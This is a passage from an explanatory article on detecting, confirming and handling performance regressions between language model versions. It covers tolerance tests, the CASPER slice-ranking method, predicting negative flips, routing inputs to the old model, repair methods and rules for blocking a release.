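The developer can also build the tolerance into the test. With a one-point tolerance, the null hypothesis is that the slice lost at most one point. The legal questions in Portuguese still pass as one of ten candidates in the confirmation set, because their measured loss is 2.9 standard errors above the tolerance. With a three-point tolerance, the loss is only 2.3 standard errors above it, and they fail. This calculation uses the score difference and its standard error because the sign test's assumption that gains and losses are equally likely no longer applies.

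*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes two purposes for such tests. *Certification* supports a formal statement that a gap exceeds the tolerance, so it has to limit false alarms. *Screening* gives early warnings and accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. The paper's certification test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true gap equals the tolerance. When the true gap is smaller, that chance falls towards zero as the sample grows.

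Their screening tests split a group's items into two halves and pair each item in one half with an item in the other. The test statistic always includes the differences within the pairs, but it includes the pairs' sums only when the measured gap is clearly above the tolerance. With the settings they use, the more sensitive version has a 12.6% chance of a false alarm when the true gap equals the tolerance and a 5% chance when the true gap is below it.

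A looser version of the certification test would screen better than the more sensitive screening test. The screening test uses differences between two halves of the same group, which contain no information about the size of the gap. These differences are also why its false-alarm rate is still 5% even for groups with no gap. If the true gap is one standard error above the tolerance, the screening test has a 38% chance of detecting it, according to the paper's formulas. The certification test, run with the same 12.6% false-alarm rate at the tolerance, has a 44% chance and raises fewer false alarms when the gap is well below the tolerance. Screening and certification are still worth separating, but a developer can do both by running the same test at two significance levels.

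### Whether to report unconfirmed slices

A slice that fails confirmation may still be a real regression. Suppose one of the ten candidates has 24 negative and 14 positive flips among 200 confirmation questions. Its accuracy fell by five points, but its p-value of about 0.07 is far above the threshold of 0.005. A slice with a true five-point loss would usually fail this test.

The developer could report such a slice as a *lead* to investigate, rather than a finding. Webb once took this view of pattern discovery in general, arguing that researchers should expect false discoveries, skip the correction so as not to lose real ones, and test the results independently. An independent test is often practical for language models because the developer can use a slice's written description to collect new questions. About 460 new questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point loss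 in this one slice, using a one-sided 5% test.

Webb later objected to directing people to less certain patterns. In his experience, users can engage with only a few dozen patterns, and many data sets contain more well-supported ones than that. Checking leads also costs money, since ten of them would take about 4,600 fresh questions, or roughly twice as many with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. Colleagues can also easily drop the "unconfirmed" label when they pass on a named slice with a measured loss.

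The objection is strongest when the confirmed list is already long. When two model versions are compared, however, that list may be empty despite several real five-point losses, because a few hundred test items per slice can be too few to confirm them. Leads are then worth reporting if the developer keeps them in a short, separate list and gives the number of slices searched, along with each lead's loss on the confirmation set and its margin of error. Losses from the discovery set would make most leads look worse than they are.

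## What to do with a confirmed regression

A developer who has confirmed a regression can block the release, accept the loss, repair the new model, or keep the old model for the affected inputs. The right choice depends on how large the loss is and what caused it, so the developer should start by collecting more items.

### Retesting and finding the cause

The developer can use the slice's written description to collect new examples. In the customer-assistant test, the company could give both models recent Portuguese-language questions about law. Comparing their answers would give a second estimate of the regression, without the bias of reporting only slices that pass a test.

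The cause may lie outside the model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new prompt or an updated collection of documents can change a product's behaviour without a visible change to its code. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies the negative flips that appear when a company replaces only the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read.

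Swapping one component at a time shows which one is responsible. Suppose the company had rewritten its prompt for the new model. It could then test all four combinations on the legal questions in Portuguese, with these invented results:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 75% | 66% |
| New model | 74% | 65% |

The new prompt lowers the score by nine points with either model, and the new model lowers it by only one. Going back to the old prompt would recover most of the loss.

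Prompt changes can have effects of this size. Muse and colleagues kept the model the same and tested two prompt revisions made by the developers of mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. One revision mainly renamed the command for submitting a solution and clarified when to use it, and the share of bugs fixed fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The other replaced a strict text format for commands with tool calls, and the share rose from 37.8% to 62.4%.

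Length limits may also cause a regression. Sheng and Lu found that answers reaching the limit were cut off and counted as wrong, so they excluded those answers. A developer should instead raise the limit and rerun those items, because excluding items based on the new model's answers changes the slice. If the product has the same limit, customers get the cut-off answers too, and the regression is real but easy to fix.

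### CASPER: choosing which slices to test again

A later update can bring a regression back, so the slice's items belong in a permanent test set. Testing everything after every change is expensive, especially for agents that take many steps per item. Muse and colleagues developed CASPER to find the slices that got worse by running only a few items from each.

A language model can fail a single item by chance, so one failure is weaker evidence of a fault than it is in ordinary software. Muse and colleagues therefore judge whole slices. They use a rule from earlier work, under which a regression test fails if performance on at least one slice drops below a threshold, such as the old version's score.

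CASPER forms its slices before the new version runs:

1. The old version attempts every item, and the developer records its results and a log of its steps.
2. CASPER calculates ten numbers from each log, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edited the same file.
3. An evolutionary algorithm divides the items into slices that don't overlap. It repeatedly combines and alters the best divisions found so far. It favours slices on which the old version nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and whose logs are similar to each other but different from those of other slices.

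After a change, CASPER ranks the slices:

1. The new version attempts between one and four items from each slice.
2. Two classifiers, trained on other changes, predict whether each slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. They use the change in the failure rate on the tested items and the share of the slice that those items represent.
3. Slices predicted to be worse come first, then improved ones, then unchanged ones. Within each group, CASPER puts first the slices whose new logs imply the largest change in the chance of success.

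Muse and colleagues tested this on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using two model changes and the two prompt revisions. The ranking score in the table is the area under a curve that plots the share of worsened slices a developer has found against the share of the list they have checked. For this score, the researchers balanced the data so that half the slices had got worse.

| Change | Tasks solved | Slices that got worse | Ranking score, one task per slice | Ranking score, four tasks per slice | Random order |
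|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| First prompt revision | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Second prompt revision | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

CASPER beat the random order for every change and every number of tasks per slice, by 8% to 49%. But the random scores are surprisingly low. If the area is measured under the whole curve, a random order should average about 0.5 and a perfect one about 0.75. Against a baseline of 0.5, testing one task per slice would be no better than chance for either change of model. Testing four per slice would still help, but that takes 208 of the 500 tasks, or 240 for the second prompt revision.

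The published scores also come from whichever of 12 configurations did best on each change. With three tasks per slice, the configurations scored between 0.37 and 0.52 on the Claude update, so some did worse than the random order.

Chance probably explains some of the worsened slices. A slice counted as worse if it had one more failure than before, and slices contained only 5 to 19 tasks. CASPER also builds slices on which the old version's results are nearly uniform, with an average consistency above 97%. A slice where the old version solved every task can only stay the same or get worse, and one where it solved none can't get worse. Putting the old version's successes first should therefore beat a random order, without running the new version. Muse and colleagues did not compare CASPER with that rule.

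CASPER fixes its slices in advance from the old version's results and logs, whereas exceptional model mining searches for losses. CASPER's slices may therefore cut across the group of inputs that got worse. The slices also don't describe the input, so a developer who wanted more items for one would have to run the old version on candidates and compare the logs. CASPER is better suited to deciding which existing tests to run first.

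### Predicting individual negative flips

A developer who could predict which inputs would become negative flips could send only those to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of these flips in six updates to Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, using six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They analysed the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was much stronger.

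Some signals came from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two models, such as how differently they predicted each word of an answer. The researchers scored how well each signal ranked negative flips above other items using ROC AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 as a predictor of regressions in the five main updates, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. A company can't identify those questions without an answer key. Across all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new model may be wrong, but the old model was often wrong on the same questions.

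Comparing the models helped more often on programming and harder mathematics, but not consistently. On HumanEval, adding a measure of how differently the two models predicted the old model's answer raised the score by 0.34 for one Gemma update and lowered it by 0.14 for a Mistral update. No signal worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely helped.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

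| Update and benchmark | Negative flips repaired | Correct answers lost | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 12 of 45 | About 16 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 8 of 26 | About 8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | About 2 | +1.8 |

The signals caught more flips than random choice would have, but the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The gain was only about three problems. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so even that gain may not carry over to new inputs.

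### Sending a whole slice to the old model

Routing by slice requires no prediction about individual answers. In the customer-assistant test, sending the 400 legal questions in Portuguese to the old model would repair 60 negative flips and lose 20 positive ones. The total would rise from 7,300 correct answers to 7,340. In general:

gain in overall accuracy = −*w* × *d*

Here *w* is the slice's share of all items and *d* is its score difference. This is the quality measure from the search, with a size exponent of 1 and no tolerance, so ranking slices by it also ranks them by how much the company would gain from routing each one.

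A perfect predictor of individual flips would do far better, repairing all 600 negative flips and reaching 7,900 correct answers, but Sheng and Lu's results suggest that predictors are still far from that accurate. The gain from routing a confirmed slice is small but fairly dependable, and slice routing runs only one model per request. Most signals that compare models require both to process every input, and they use internal values that many commercial models don't expose.

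However, the router has to recognise the slice. Suppose it finds 360 of the 400 legal questions but also sends 400 other questions to the old model by mistake. The company gains about 36 correct answers on the legal questions and loses about 14 on the others, for a net gain of about 22. The company also has to keep the old model running, which may be impossible if an outside provider withdraws it.

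*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2025) uses decision trees to combine models without choosing a few slices in advance. For each model, the method fits many trees to random resamples of the data, and each tree estimates how well that model does on different kinds of input. A model's weight for a given input is the share of resamples in which it appears to be the best. The combined prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

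In a simulation, combining four models this way raised the average AUC from between 0.68 and 0.69 to 0.74. The researchers had given the models different flaws, so combining them could help a lot. Successive versions of one model may share more weaknesses. The combination also usually outperformed each of four existing models of lung cancer risk.

A developer can't average two written answers in this way, but could send each question to the model with the higher weight. If both versions were tested on the same items, fitting the trees directly to the score differences would be simpler. Either way, a combination of many trees has no readable description, so the company could no longer easily explain which customers get the old model.

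If the old model is no longer available, the new one could decline to answer risky questions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) proposes using separate data to set the threshold for declining, taking into account how many correct answers that threshold would suppress. Declining every question in a slice is a crude alternative. For the legal questions in Portuguese, it would prevent 140 wrong answers but lose 260 correct ones.

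### Repairing the new model

Early repair methods tried to reduce negative flips everywhere, rather than fix a particular slice. *Positive-Congruent Training* trains the new model to resemble the old one, especially where the old one was right:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (α + β × *c*) × distance between the two models' outputs

Here *c* is 1 if the old model got the training example right and 0 otherwise, and λ, α and β set how much each part counts. When the researchers retrained an image classifier with the same design, this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving more weight to examples the old model got right cut the negative flip rate only to 5.72%.

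Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mixed the two models' parameters after training:

mixed parameters = α × old parameters + (1 − α) × new parameters

Raising α restores more of the old model's correct answers but eventually erases the new model's gains. In tests on text classifiers, the method and its variants reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three without losing accuracy. The method requires two models with matching parameters, and the researchers trained the new model starting from the old one.

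*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) covers language models that a developer adapts to one task through a small add-on called an *adapter*. When the underlying model changes, the developer trains a new adapter, which MUSCLE then trains further, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This training keeps the adapted model close to the new model's predictions where it already predicts the correct next token, and moves it towards the old model's predictions where it doesn't.

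On a language-understanding test, MUSCLE cut the negative flip rate for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%. But it also raised the new model's accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, and fewer mistakes mean fewer negative flips. Relative to the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were independent, the reduction was only about 21%. On the same test, MUSCLE slightly increased negative flips for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. When the old model was very weak at mathematics, MUSCLE lowered the new model's accuracy by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the old model's biases could carry over to the new one.

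Some newer work still targets flips in general. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that must learn new categories. Adding categories can narrow the gap between the correct category's score and the others, so a slight shift changes the answer. The method tries to preserve that gap for the old categories. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates restoring lost abilities in language models by "transplantation", without retraining. The approach assumes that the computations for a given task are concentrated in a few of the model's inner layers.

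Work on safety training is closer to repairing a slice, because it restores one behaviour while trying to leave the rest alone. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) uses one loss term to restore safe behaviour and another to preserve abilities the model gained in later training. Training begins with all the weight on safety and ends with equal weight on both, and the paper reports that this achieves both aims. *TRACE* (2026) trains a separate "safety patch" by alternating between further training that damages the model's refusals and patch updates that restore them, so the patch learns to work at different stages of damage.

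A developer could build a similar repair for legal questions in Portuguese, with one set of examples on which the model should improve and another on which it should not get worse. The developer can use the slice's description to decide which training examples to collect, but must keep the confirmation items out of the training data.

A repair creates another new version, which may have regressions of its own. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) concludes that developers should measure forgetting over the whole sequence of training stages, because each stage can weaken what the model learned in earlier ones. After a repair, the developer should therefore compare the repaired model with the old model and search all the slices again.

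### When a loss should block a release

Researchers have proposed both strict and tolerant rules. Muse and colleagues' rule can be very strict, because an update fails if a single slice falls below the old version's score. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* proposed training a new model to allow either no negative flips or no more than a fixed share of them.

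The main argument for a strict rule is that gains elsewhere don't help the people who lose something. *Positive-Congruent Training* notes that any regression can break software that processes the model's outputs. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that people learn what a model can do and have to adjust when it changes. In their view, even replacing one wrong answer with another can harm users, because they may have found ways to work around the old one.

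A strict rule would block nearly every update, though. Each of the four changes in the CASPER study made at least seven slices worse, including the prompt revision that raised the share of solved tasks by 24.6 points. Confirmation tests would remove some of those slices, but larger test sets would also confirm more trivial losses, such as a half-point drop in a slice of 100,000 items. Companies that tested more thoroughly would then block more releases, which would give them a reason to test less. Blocking the update in the customer-assistant test would also deprive customers of 300 additional correct answers per 10,000 questions.

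A less strict rule could use a tolerance and severity weights like those in the search. Zhou divides the risks of language models in regulated software into six categories, including factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy breaches and unfair treatment. A company could set a lower tolerance for the more serious categories.

The result depends heavily on the weights. The new customer assistant loses 40 correct answers on legal questions in Portuguese and gains 340 on everything else. If all other errors count equally, total harm rises only if a wrong answer to one of those legal questions is more than 8.5 times as bad as an ordinary error. As in the search, the company should set the weights before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always find weights that allow the release.

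A single weighted total also lets gains for most customers outweigh any loss for a few, so each slice needs its own limit on losses. Losses within that limit can still add up across releases. With a one-point limit per release, a slice could lose 0.9 points in each of 12 releases and end up almost 11 points worse without ever exceeding the limit. Comparing each release with a fixed earlier version, as well as with the one it replaces, would catch this.

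Weighting losses by harm and setting a limit for each slice is therefore more workable than blocking a release over any confirmed loss. It also allows a partial release. If the company can reliably send the legal questions in Portuguese to the old model, it can use the new one for everything else. The case for blocking the release is strongest when the loss is serious and the company can neither repair it nor send the affected questions to another model.

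Waiting for a confirmed loss is too lenient for dangerous inputs, because a slice may have too few items to confirm one. For a short list of dangerous slices chosen in advance, the company could instead require evidence that any loss is within the tolerance. If the two models are equally good, ruling out a five-point loss in one of these slices takes about as many items as detecting one, or roughly 370 if 15% of items flip. The company can keep the old model for those inputs until it has enough items.
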